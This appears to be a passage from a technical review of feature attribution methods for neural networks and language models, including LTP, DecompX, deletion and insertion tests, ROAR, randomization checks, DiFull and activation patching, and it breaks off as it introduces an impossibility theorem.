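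Working forwards and working backwards give the same result whenever the layers between input and output are frozen into a fixed linear map. Working backwards takes much less computation because it uses one vector per position for all tokens and components, whereas forward decomposition needs a separate vector for each part. On a set of questions about short passages, the backward method LTP took 129 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the forward method DePass took 5,452 seconds.

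LTP freezes less than DecompX. In attention, it gives the values half the weight and the queries and keys a quarter each. For the softmax, it uses AttnLRP's linear approximation. In gated feed-forward layers, it gives half the weight to each of the two multiplied signals and uses the ratio $\phi(z)/z$ for the activation function. LTP is therefore very close to AttnLRP, and both are versions of input times gradient with a modified backward pass. Jantsch and colleagues don't include AttnLRP in their main comparison, so that comparison can't show that LTP improves on AttnLRP.

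Methods that share this softmax rule also share its weaknesses. When the softmax saturates, the token that directed a head's attention gets little credit, and the scores don't satisfy completeness. Jantsch and colleagues report an average normalised gap between the scores and the target logit of 0.73, compared with 1.01 for ordinary input times gradient, where 0 is a perfect match.

LTP can also miss a token or component that works by suppressing competing predictions. If a head only lowers the logit for "Bob" by 3, it makes "Alice" more probable but contributes nothing to the logit for "Alice". Using the difference between the two logits as the target, as Chen and colleagues do, would give the head a score of 3.

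Forward decomposition has a similar relationship to gradients. DecompX's ratio, frozen attention weights and frozen normalisation make the network linear for a given input. Apart from its treatment of biases, DecompX therefore gives the same scores as a backward pass with those quantities frozen, which is essentially CP-LRP. DePass doesn't reduce to this, because its softmax makes each token's share of a neuron depend nonlinearly on all the other parts. Agreement between DecompX and CP-LRP, or between LTP and AttnLRP, comes largely from the arithmetic and shouldn't count as independent support for either method.

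## How faithfulness is tested, and how the tests mislead

Two attribution methods can agree because they share most of their arithmetic, so checking whether they agree can't replace testing them against the model. Most tests of faithfulness change the input according to the scores and record what the model does. Others change the network and check whether the scores change too. All of these tests involve choices that can determine which method ranks first.

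### Deletion and insertion curves

The most popular tests remove or restore features in the order of their scores. For deletion, we sort the features from highest score to lowest, replace them one at a time with a fill value, and run the model after each step. If $u_1, \dots, u_d$ is that order and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input with the features in $S$ replaced, then

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(x_{\setminus\{u_1,\dots,u_i\}}\big).$$

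A low value is good, because it means the output fell quickly. Insertion starts from an input made entirely of the fill value and restores the features in the same order:

$$\text{Insertion} = \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(x_{\setminus\{u_{i+1},\dots,u_d\}}\big).$$

A good ranking gives a high average output for insertion and a low one for deletion. Suppose a model adds up three features that contribute 3, 2 and 1. Taking the features from largest to smallest contribution, deletion gives outputs of 3, 1 and 0, with an average of 1.33, and insertion gives 3, 5 and 6, with an average of 4.67. In the reverse order, the averages are 2.67 for deletion and 3.33 for insertion. Both tests depend only on the order of the features, so attribution scores of 100, 2 and 1 would get the same results as the correct scores.

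MoRF removes the most relevant features first and is the same as the deletion curve. LeRF removes the least relevant features first and, with the same fill value, is the insertion curve read backwards. Papers don't always use these names consistently. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), the formula for the "deletion curve" removes the least relevant features first.

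Schulz and colleagues combine the two orders. They cut an image into tiles 8 or 14 pixels wide, rank the tiles by their total attribution, and replace them with a constant value. They rescale the target's probability $p$ to

$$s = \frac{p-b}{t-b},$$

where $t$ is the network's average top probability on intact images and $b$ is its average output on fully degraded ones. The final score is the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves, which is zero on average for a random order. They use both curves because a small, meaningless change can disrupt a neural network. A method could do well on MoRF alone by finding the tiles that confuse the network fastest, whether or not they hold any evidence.

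The two curves also differ on redundant evidence. If an irrelevant feature C is added to the earlier two-switch model, where either A or B is enough, inserting features in the order A, C, B gives outputs of 1, 1 and 1, the same as the order A, B, C. The insertion score is therefore no worse for a map that leaves out the second switch, as an IBA map may do. The deletion score is worse, because deleting in the order A, C, B gives 1, 1 and 0, while A, B, C gives 1, 0 and 0. Insertion therefore suits IBA, while deletion suits Inverse IBA. Occlusion gives A, B and C the same score of zero, so its result on either curve depends on how the tester breaks ties.

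### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a fake heatmap

Researchers who work with text often use a single point from each curve. Let $r$ be the highest-scoring words, for example the top 20%. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus r}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r),$$

where $f(r)$ is the output when only the words in $r$ remain. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Both values depend on the size of $r$, so the comparison is only fair if every method selects the same number of words.

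Some image tests use the heatmap to set how much of each part of the image is kept. Average Drop multiplies the image by the heatmap, whose scores range from 0 to 1, and measures the average percentage by which the model's confidence falls. If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the drop for that image is 33%. Average Increase is the share of images for which confidence rises. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) lists both among the measures used for class activation maps, which are heatmaps that combine a network's feature maps.

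*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) shows that a deliberately useless method, Fake-CAM, gets almost ideal scores on both Average Drop and Average Increase. Its heatmap is the same for every image, with a value of 1 everywhere except the top-left pixel, which is 0. The model therefore receives almost the whole image, so its confidence hardly falls, and Average Increase counts any rise in confidence, however small.

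One response is the composite score ADCC, which combines Average Drop with measures of the map's coherence and complexity. This should penalise a map that covers the whole image, but someone has to decide how heavily to weight compactness, and a model may rely on the whole image. Deletion and insertion curves avoid the Fake-CAM problem more simply, because they use only the order of the scores, and Fake-CAM gives all but one pixel the same score.

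### Soft masking and the number of words kept

The same weakness affects a newer test for language models. Removing whole words can produce inputs unlike normal text, so the soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency mask words at random, based on each word's score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The sufficiency test keeps a word's embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. The comprehensiveness test keeps it with probability $1-s_i$.

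The test then measures how far the probabilities of the next token have moved, using the Hellinger distance:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big[\sum_v \big(\sqrt{p_v}-\sqrt{p'_v}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}.$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, with $p_v$ the probability of token $v$ before masking and $p'_v$ its probability afterwards. If $\Delta_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero, then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\;\Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

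High values are meant to be good on both tests. But an attribution that gives every word a score of 1 keeps every word in the first test and removes every word in the second, so it gets a value of 1 on both without distinguishing between words.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that the number of words kept affects real comparisons of attribution methods. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while most gradient methods kept about 20 and Value Zeroing kept 8. Random scores beat six of the seven real methods on Soft-NS, all except Huang and Chan's own, which kept 62 words.

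Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that the average is a fixed value $\pi$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, suppose one method gives every word a score of 0.8 and another gives every word 0.2. With $\pi = 0.5$, the scores are raised to powers of about 3.1 and 0.43, so both methods give every word 0.5. This never changes the ranking of the words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

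The correction clearly helped with sufficiency. Averaged over five datasets, random scores now came last for both language models. The correction helped less with comprehensiveness, so unequal retention wasn't the only problem. Random scores still beat three of the eight real methods for one model and two for the other, and on a set of short film-review sentences they came first for one model.

Dividing by $\Delta_0$ can also mislead. On a set of yes/no questions, several methods scored above 2 on corrected Soft-NC, so removing part of the input moved the output more than twice as far as removing all of it. This can happen when a model answers an all-zero input much as it answered the original. $\Delta_0$ is then small, and dividing by it inflates every method's score, which gives that dataset extra weight in the average.

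### The fill value can decide the ranking

Tests of attributions, like attributions themselves, depend on the baseline. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 photographs and a standard image classifier. They varied the fill value, using random noise, constant colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and images stripped of some spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much that a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a suitable fill.

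Even in a linear model, the best feature ranking can depend on how features are removed. Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 2), where the output is 5, and use a test in which lower outputs after each removal are better. If we replace removed features with zeros, removing $x_1$ first gives outputs of 2 and then 0, while removing $x_2$ first gives 3 and then 0, so the best ranking puts $x_1$ first. Suppose we instead add random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, which is one of the fills Picard and colleagues analyse. Starting with $x_1$ then gives average outputs of 6.5 and 7, while starting with $x_2$ gives 5.5 and 7, so the best ranking puts $x_2$ first.

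Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, filling removed features with zeros favours methods that rank features by value times weight, such as input times gradient, occlusion, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline. They also state that adding noise favours ranking features with the largest gradient first, but they have the sign wrong. Their noise is never negative, so it raises the output through every positive weight, and ranking the largest gradient first gives the worst deletion score. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that different fills favour different methods.

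Insertion rankings were much more stable on the image classifier, but that stability came from a flaw in the test. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image lay from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from strongly off-distribution images, because the test starts from an image that is all fill. An attribution can score well by quickly restoring something the network recognises, even if the network didn't rely on it in the full photograph. Deletion gets most of its score from the early steps, when the image is nearly intact, so its inputs are more realistic.

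Choosing a better fill is hard because the fills that removed the most information also produced the strangest images. The fills weren't neutral either, since the classifier confidently assigned classes to most images made up only of fill. Realistic fills have a different weakness, which is that they can put back the evidence they are meant to remove. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A generative model used to fill in the background will paint more snow, so the evidence remains. If it is used to fill in the dog instead, it will replace the dog with snow and add to the evidence.

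Picard and colleagues propose a separate fill for each network, an image optimised so that the activations just before the final layer are all zero. They report that this fill removes more information while staying closer to the training data. However, they measure information by the size of the network's logits, and zero activations reduce the logits to the final layer's constant biases, so the fill's good result on that measure follows largely from how it is made.

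Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score gives the same quantity as the area between LeRF and MoRF. Earlier work had recommended this difference as a more stable score, but Picard and colleagues tested 12 methods with 10 fills and found that the rankings still depended on the fill. Møller and colleagues, by contrast, found that three methods on one network kept the same order with fills of noise, zeros and blur. But these three methods were far apart under most fills, and the lead of the first over the second fell from 0.20 with zeros to 0.06 with blur. A change of that size could easily reorder a dozen methods with closer scores.

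### Retraining after removal

Another way to avoid off-distribution inputs is to train a new network on the altered images. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", does this for a whole dataset. For each attribution method, we replace the highest-scoring fraction $t$ of pixels in every training and test image, train a new network $f_t$ from scratch, and compute

$$\text{accuracy}(f) - \text{accuracy}(f_t).$$

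A large drop in accuracy after retraining counts in the attribution method's favor. Schulz and colleagues note that this test takes a lot of computation. Testing ten methods at five removal fractions takes 50 training runs, before any repeats to average out the randomness of training.

The more basic problem is that $f_t$ is a different network from the one we wanted to explain. Suppose two features each identify the class perfectly and the original network uses only the first. A faithful attribution marks the first feature, and we remove it. The new network learns to use the second, so its accuracy stays at 100% and the attribution appears worthless. ROAR therefore gives better scores to methods that mark every copy of the evidence, including copies the original network did not use. It measures how much the remaining pixels reveal about the true label across a dataset, which is closer to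 Shannon information flow than to the explanation of one prediction.

The holes can also carry information. If a method removes a bird-shaped region from every picture of a bird, the new network can learn to recognise the shape of the hole. Accuracy would then stay high even though the method had found the right pixels.

### Tests that share a method's arithmetic

Sensitivity-n checks the sizes of the scores as well as their order. For one image, we draw many random sets $T$ of $n$ pixels and calculate the correlation

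$$\operatorname{corr}\Big(\sum_{i\in T} R_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus T})\Big),$$

where $R_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. A correlation of 1 means that the total attribution of a set predicts the drop in output, up to a constant and a scale factor. Schulz and colleagues used 100 sets for each of 1,000 images, with zeros as the fill, and varied $n$ from one pixel to 80% of the image. When they masked scattered single pixels, every method's correlation was below about 0.1, too low to tell the methods apart. Masking tiles of 8 by 8 pixels raised the correlations to as much as 0.3.

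With these tiles, occlusion using patches of the same size was perfect for small $n$. When $T$ is a single tile, its occlusion score is by definition the drop in output that the test measures, so the correlation has to be 1. This result doesn't show how well occlusion would do if the test used a different fill or tile size. The advantage fades as $n$ grows because occlusion doesn't measure how tiles act together. IBA did best once the test masked more than about 2% of the image.

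Other pairs of methods and tests also use similar calculations. Since input times gradient is exact in a linear model, gradient methods should do well on Sensitivity-n wherever a network is nearly linear. Huang and Chan's version of soft masking keeps the attention weights at their original values when it masks words. This suits CP-LRP, DecompX and similar vector methods, which also freeze the attention weights and so miss the same effects, those a word has by changing these weights.

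Tuning can create a less visible overlap between a method and its test. Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's layer, noise penalty and other settings by searching for the best score on the degradation test, which measures the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. They then compared IBA on the same test with methods run with their developers' recommended settings. IBA's results on Sensitivity-n are better evidence because they did not tune it for that test.

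### Training a method on the curve itself

Møller and colleagues go further and train an attribution method to maximise the insertion curve. Their method, Ra-NEM, is a second network that reads the classifier's internal activations and outputs a score for every pixel. For each training image, the procedure adds some random noise to the scores, picks a random number $k$, and keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring pixels. It fills in the rest and adjusts the second network to raise

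$$p\big(c \mid x \text{ with only the top } k \text{ pixels kept}\big),$$

where $c$ is the class that the classifier chose for the full image. Since $k$ is random, this improves the whole insertion curve on average. The fill is zeros, a blurred copy of the image, or noise, chosen at random.

The main test used by Møller and colleagues takes an insertion score, with blur as the fill, and subtracts a deletion score, with zeros as the fill, so Ra-NEM has trained on both fills. Ra-NEM got the highest average score over four classifiers but came fifth on one of them, VGG16. Møller and colleagues suggest that it ranked lower there because it predicts the map in one pass, without measuring how the classifier responds when pixels are removed from that particular image.

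The argument for training Ra-NEM on these curves is that if they measure something desirable, optimising them directly is principled. That is reasonable for a user who wants to know which pixels preserve a prediction under those fills. But Ra-NEM's high average then mainly shows that the training worked, and can't also be evidence that the curves measure faithfulness. Ra-NEM also did well at finding the smallest set of pixels whose removal changes the predicted class, but that is another removal test, with the removed pixels set to zero.

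### Randomizing the network

Any of these tests could miss a method that just outlines the main object, since classifiers often rely on that object. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check for this in 2018. We replace the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting with the last, until the whole network is random, and recompute the heatmap at each stage. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't reflect what the network learned.

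Schulz and colleagues ran the check on 200 images, comparing heatmaps by structural similarity (SSIM). SSIM measures how closely brightness, contrast and pattern match in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images. Randomizing only the last layer reduced the average similarity by about 0.4 for IBA, and by more than 0.4 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Heatmaps from LRP and guided backpropagation stayed similar even after much of the network was random. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass.

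Randomization sometimes turned an LRP heatmap into its negative. Schulz and colleagues counted the original and its negative as similar, which seems fair because the shapes hadn't changed. The LRP version they tested passes relevance only through negative contributions, so it is one-signed like the $z^+$ rule. Its failure therefore doesn't show that the signed LRP rule also fails.

Failing this check is strong evidence against a method, but even a method that returned new random numbers each time would pass easily, so passing is only weak evidence in favour. For the same reason, a larger drop in similarity isn't necessarily better. Shattered gradients make a heatmap speckled, and new weights produce new speckle, so the check probably favours noisy gradient maps over smooth ones such as IBA's, which may keep some of the same broad shapes when the weights change.

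The check is even less informative for methods that train a second network. Schulz and colleagues warn that their results for the Readout Bottleneck are of limited value because they didn't retrain it for the randomized classifier. The same objection applies to Ra-NEM. Møller and colleagues report an average rank correlation of just 0.051 between Ra-NEM's maps before and after randomization, and count this as a pass. But randomizing the classifier scrambles the activations that Ra-NEM takes as input, so its maps would change even if it had only learned to outline objects from those activations.

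### Networks with disconnected regions

Researchers can also build a network in which some parts of the input can't affect the target. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, do this with a test called DiFull, for "fully disconnected". They arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid, pass each one separately through the network's convolutional layers, and give each its own classifier at the end. The score for the top-left photograph then depends on that photograph alone, and any attribution to the other three is wrong. With $A^+(p)$ the positive attribution of pixel $p$, the test computes

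$$L = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell}} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)}.$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, so the test detects methods that highlight everything typical of a class, whether or not the network used it.

In an ordinary network, we couldn't call such attributions wrong. Rao and colleagues give the example of two breeds of dog in opposite corners of the grid, where the second dog affects the score for the first breed because the two share low-level features. DiFull also avoids fill values. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) explains that a filled patch can still influence a network through its shape and position, while a connection with a weight of zero carries no signal.

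Gradient methods were nearly perfect on DiFull, and occlusion did well. Both results follow almost entirely from DiFull's construction, because a disconnected pixel has a gradient of exactly zero and covering it doesn't change the output. On the same kind of grid with an ordinary network, pixel-level gradient maps were almost as likely to give positive attribution outside the target photograph as inside it. DiFull can't detect that kind of noise within a photograph, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether attributions inside the permitted cell are correct.

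It does expose other faults. Grad-CAM, which averages gradients over the whole grid before weighting the feature maps, highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. RISE, which scores pixels using random masks, gave noisy results for about half the images, because an irrelevant pixel gets credit whenever it shares a mask with a relevant one. LRP did well, but Rao and colleagues point out that it lacks implementation invariance, so someone could build an equivalent network in which relevance reaches the disconnected photographs.

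Attention rollout would fail a test based on the same idea. If we set the output matrix of every attention head to zero, no token can affect any other position, but the attention weights remain, so rollout would still give scores to other tokens. IFR would pass because a zero vector has a proximity of zero.

Rao and colleagues also warn against comparing methods at different depths. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and gradient methods at the pixels, so Grad-CAM explains only a small part of the network. In tests on grids of photographs with an ordinary network, integrated gradients and input times gradient located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM when all three were applied at the last layer. IBA is usually applied at a middle layer, which could give it a similar advantage over methods applied at the pixels.

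### Agreement with interventions, and valid inputs

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions, such as replacing tokens with a mask. The first condition is agreement. The scores must predict the effect of each intervention on the target's logit to within a tolerance $\xi$:

$$\big|\Delta\ell - \widehat{\Delta\ell}\big| \le \xi,$$

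where $\Delta\ell$ is the measured change and $\widehat{\Delta\ell}$ is the change that the scores imply. The second is validity, which requires that the model's training covered the altered inputs.

Madsen and colleagues argue that gradient methods fail the first condition, because the effect of a tiny change may not match the effect of removing a token. Perturbation methods fail the second when the values they fill in are off-distribution. In these terms, completeness is agreement for a single intervention, replacing the whole input with the baseline. IBA's guarantee also concerns a single intervention, adding the noise that the optimiser found. That intervention isn't valid in this sense, because an ordinary network was never trained with such noise.

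Most of the removal tests above measure something like agreement without ensuring that the altered inputs are valid. ROAR makes them valid, but only for a different network. Madsen and colleagues instead train a language model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct text in which a random share of the tokens is masked. Because the model sees masks in training, it can score a token by how much the logit falls when a mask replaces that token.

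For single tokens, those scores meet the agreement condition automatically, since each score is the measured effect. They may not predict what happens when two tokens are masked together. If a text states a fact twice, both statements may score zero, which predicts that masking both will have no effect, but doing so could change the answer completely. The inputs are valid in either case. Whether the attribution counts as faithful depends on whether the family of interventions includes masking both statements, which the definition leaves to the user.

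## Whether the methods agree with one another

Logical OR and XOR are small enough to work through by hand, and they show how far correct scores from different methods can diverge.

### OR and XOR

We can write the two functions as

$$\mathrm{OR} = \min(1,\; x_1+x_2), \qquad \mathrm{XOR} = x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2.$$

For inputs of 0 or 1, OR gives 1 when at least one input is 1, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one is. The formulas also cover the values in between so we can compute gradients. We explain the output at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). Mutual information needs inputs that vary, so for those rows we treat the inputs as independent fair coin flips. The two inputs always get equal scores, so the table gives one number for both.

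| Measure | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mutual information with the output | 0.311 bits | 0 bits |
| The same, given the other input | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |

OR is the two-switch model from earlier, so occlusion again gives 0. The gradient is also 0, because the inputs sum to 2, above the cap of 1. On the straight line from the baseline, the output rises with slope 1 in each input until halfway and then stays flat, so integrated gradients (IG) gives each input 0.5.

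The OR output is 1 in three of the four equally likely cases, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. The output is certain when $x_1$ is 1, but it equals $x_2$ when $x_1$ is 0, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so $x_1$ provides 0.311 bits of information about the output. Someone who already knows $x_2$ learns 1 bit from $x_1$ when $x_2$ is 0 and nothing when $x_2$ is 1, or 0.5 bits on average.

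For XOR, the output at (1, 1) is 0. The gradient for $x_1$ is $1-2x_2 = -1$. Setting $x_1$ to 0 raises the output to 1, so occlusion also gives −1. Along IG's path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient falls steadily from 1 to −1 and averages 0, so IG gives $x_1$ a score of 0. Completeness requires the IG scores to sum to 0 because the output is 0 at both ends of the path. The mutual information figures come from the earlier example with two coin flips.

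These numbers are all correct. Two methods can also give the same number for unrelated reasons. IG and mutual information both give 0 for XOR, but if we change the input to (1, 0), IG gives $x_1$ a score of 1. The mutual information of $x_1$ stays at 0 because it is computed over all four inputs.

Other information-flow methods need more than the function and the input. Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) can replace one of the OR inputs with noise, but it has to keep both XOR inputs because replacing either with a coin flip would make the output wrong half the time. Attention rollout and Information Flow Routes (IFR) depend on the network that computes the function. If a transformer attends equally to both inputs and computes the answer in its feed-forward layers, rollout scores the inputs equally and can't distinguish OR from XOR.

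Attention can still be useful for such functions. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) tests attribution methods on tasks built from AND, OR and XOR, and finds that a basic aggregation of attention weights did best on the tasks that combined XOR with other functions. One possible reason is that an input can receive attention even when its positive and negative effects cancel.

### When the methods must agree

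No set of scores could describe every removal from OR correctly. Removing either input alone leaves the output unchanged, so both scores must be 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the scores must sum to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this for input times gradient, IG, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), DeepLIFT and occlusion. The scores from these methods predict the effect of removing sets of inputs of every size only if the model is linear, in which case all five methods give the same scores. In their tests, the methods were practically equivalent on a very shallow classifier of film reviews. We can infer from this agreement that the classifier was nearly linear, so it is not evidence that the methods would agree on a deeper network.

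On a network that recognises handwritten digits, occlusion and IG gave different attribution maps for the same image of a zero. Only IG gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit. Ancona and colleagues then removed pixels in the order each method ranked them. Occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels IG's order had the larger effect. They suggest that occlusion better describes each pixel in isolation, while IG better captures the combined effect of many pixels. The OR function shows the same difference, with occlusion scores of 0 and IG scores of 0.5.

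### Rank correlations on trained transformers

Most comparisons on trained models use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two methods rank the features, regardless of the sizes of the scores. It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

Abnar and Zuidema compared attention scores with blank-out and with gradients on 2,000 sentences. They used their small 2020 model, which predicts with 96% accuracy whether a verb is singular or plural.

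| Attention score | Correlation with blank-out | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Raw attention, final layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout, final layer | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow, final layer | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Rollout and flow agree with blank-out much more closely than the final layer's raw weights do. But the first layer's raw weights agree with it almost as closely as rollout does, and they require no calculation across layers. Rollout's agreement with blank-out also varied widely from sentence to sentence, with a spread of 0.24 around an average of 0.71.

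These correlations can depend heavily on a single token. In the first layer, rollout differs from raw attention only by the extra weight that the classification token gives itself, yet its correlation with blank-out is 0.32, compared with 0.69 for raw attention. One token can make this much difference because the inputs are short. If two rankings of ten tokens are identical, moving one token from last place to first in one of them lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.45.

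Agreement was much weaker on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT that Abnar and Zuidema tested on 100 sentences from a sentiment dataset. The final-layer correlations with gradients were 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for flow and 0.09 for raw attention.

Correlations were also weaker for a larger model on grammatical agreement, the kind of task on which rollout had reached 0.71. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports correlations with blank-out for BERT before and after fine-tuning. These were −0.10 and −0.07 for rollout, 0.17 and 0.19 for the vector-based method ALTI, and 0.26 and 0.31 for Value Zeroing. Value Zeroing had an advantage because, like blank-out, it works by removing tokens.

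A method could find the important word and still score as low as the highest of these figures. One word determines the answer in these sentences, so the order of the remaining words may be mostly noise. If a method always ranked that word first among ten tokens and ordered the other nine at random, its average correlation with blank-out would be 0.27.

In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) trained transformers to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements. They compared rollout scores, averaged over the test set, with expected gradients, the version of IG that averages over many baselines. Depending on the network's depth, the two methods shared an average of 50% to 78% of their top six features, where chance would give about 8%. But the rank correlation over all 72 features was close to zero.

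The two results are compatible, because two rankings of 72 features that have the same top four and are otherwise unrelated have a correlation of only about 0.16. Rollout's lower ranks also rest on small differences. In the trained networks, moving about 7% of the total score between features would have made all the scores equal. Rollout rankings from separate training runs had correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.80 with each other, lower than for expected gradients. Biccari and colleagues therefore treat rollout as a description of attention, not a faithful attribution of the whole model.

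### Disagreement among standard methods

Gradient and perturbation methods don't reliably agree with each other, or even with other methods of the same type. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared two perturbation methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, and four gradient methods on tables, news articles and photographs. The COMPAS dataset, one of those they used, describes criminal defendants by seven features, including age and number of prior crimes. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave feature rankings that were negatively correlated for some defendants.

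The gradient methods divided predictably according to what they compute. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and both measure sensitivity to small changes in the input. Input times gradient agreed strongly with IG, and both multiply gradients by the input or its distance from a baseline. Plain gradients disagreed strongly with both input times gradient and IG.

The amount of agreement researchers find depends on how they measure it. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues checked how many of the top five features two methods shared. COMPAS has only seven features, so any two sets of five share at least three, and random sets share about 71% on average. High overlap on this test is therefore weak evidence that the methods agree. On news articles, they compared the top 11 words, and most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of them.

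On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP and 0.001 between IG and SmoothGrad. This doesn't show that perturbation methods are more consistent in general, because LIME and Kernel SHAP scored large image segments, while IG and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, where gradients are much noisier. LIME and Kernel SHAP also work similarly, since both fit a linear model to masked inputs.

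Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered disagreements between explanations of the same prediction. In a separate user study, 86% of responses about how to resolve such disagreements were either an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or an admission that the participant did not know how.

### Agreement with interventions inside the model

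Activation patching provides a different comparison because it measures the effect of changing the model's internal activations. Researchers have used it to find circuits, sets of components that together produce a behaviour.

Ferrando and Voita compared IFR with a published circuit for GPT-2's repeated-name task. Most of the attention heads in IFR's routes were also in the circuit, but patching had not identified several of the others. Those heads were active on almost every prompt and disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for control prompts with three different names. This supports using IFR to find candidate heads. However, because they counted a head as active if it had even one connection above a threshold, the comparison tests which heads IFR finds more than how it scores them.

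The choice of control prompt mattered more in a second task, where GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. When the control year ended in 01, IFR identified the same important heads on the original and control prompts. When it ended in 00, the heads in the published circuit became less important on the control prompt. Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on the control prompt.

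However, the results that changed were IFR scores, which don't measure the same thing as patching. Suppose a head favours numbers above 41 on the original prompt and numbers above 01 on the control. IFR can give the head the same score on both prompts, because the head contributes equally to both final vectors. Patching the head would still change the answer, because it carries different content on each prompt. Patching does depend on the control prompt, just as occlusion depends on its baseline.

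Jantsch and colleagues compared patching with their backward method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP). They scored all 1,024 attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 prompts from the repeated-name task. The ordinary correlation between LTP's scores and the patching effects was 0.80, and 14 heads appeared in both methods' top 20, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39.

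About 900 of the heads had almost no causal effect, so noise could easily change their order. Among the heads that did have an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always matched. LTP therefore seems good at finding the heads that matter for this task, but its ranking of the rest means little. The test covered only heads, so it doesn't show that LTP's scores for input tokens are equally accurate.

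Chen and colleagues tested their method, UNPACK, on five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored how strongly each component influenced later ones, then removed that influence and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, the average rank correlations between the score and the drop in prediction quality ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

UNPACK was also tested on three connections that earlier patching work had found in GPT-2's repeated-name circuit. It recovered the right kind of head in at least 95% of its traces, with a median rank of 3 or better. Its rankings also differed by how information entered the copying heads. Heads that suppress the repeated name ranked first among the influences on the copying heads' queries, but only tenth among the influences on their keys.

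Those rankings left out the first layer, whose components get high credit on every prompt. Some rankings got worse when Chen and colleagues included it. When no name was repeated, components from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared in the traces 30 to 70 percentage points less often, but first-layer components appeared almost as often as when a name was repeated.

High credit for the first layer isn't necessarily a mistake. If a component adds 5 to the target on both prompts, its contribution is 5, but its patching effect is 0 because patching replaces its output with an identical one. A user who wants to know what the repeated name changed needs the patching effect.

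Gradient methods can also seem to contradict evidence about what a layer contains. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* measures, layer by layer, how much weight each method gives to the word that determines the answer. It compares this with how well a probe at the masked position can tell singular from plural. Across layers, the two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.65 for Value Zeroing, but between −0.77 and −1.00 for three gradient methods.

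The probe measures what attention has already brought to the masked position, while the gradient at the deciding word's position measures how much the later layers still depend on the vector there. Once attention has moved the information, the probe result should be high and the gradient low, so we would expect the two to show opposite trends. The paper's conclusion that gradient methods are unreliable for studying individual layers therefore doesn't follow.

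### An impossibility theorem

Two methods can also agree perfectly and still mislead someone who uses their scores to answer the wrong question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how a model's output would change if one feature changed a little, such as a loan applicant asking whether raising a particular figure would help or hurt.

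Their theorem has four premises:

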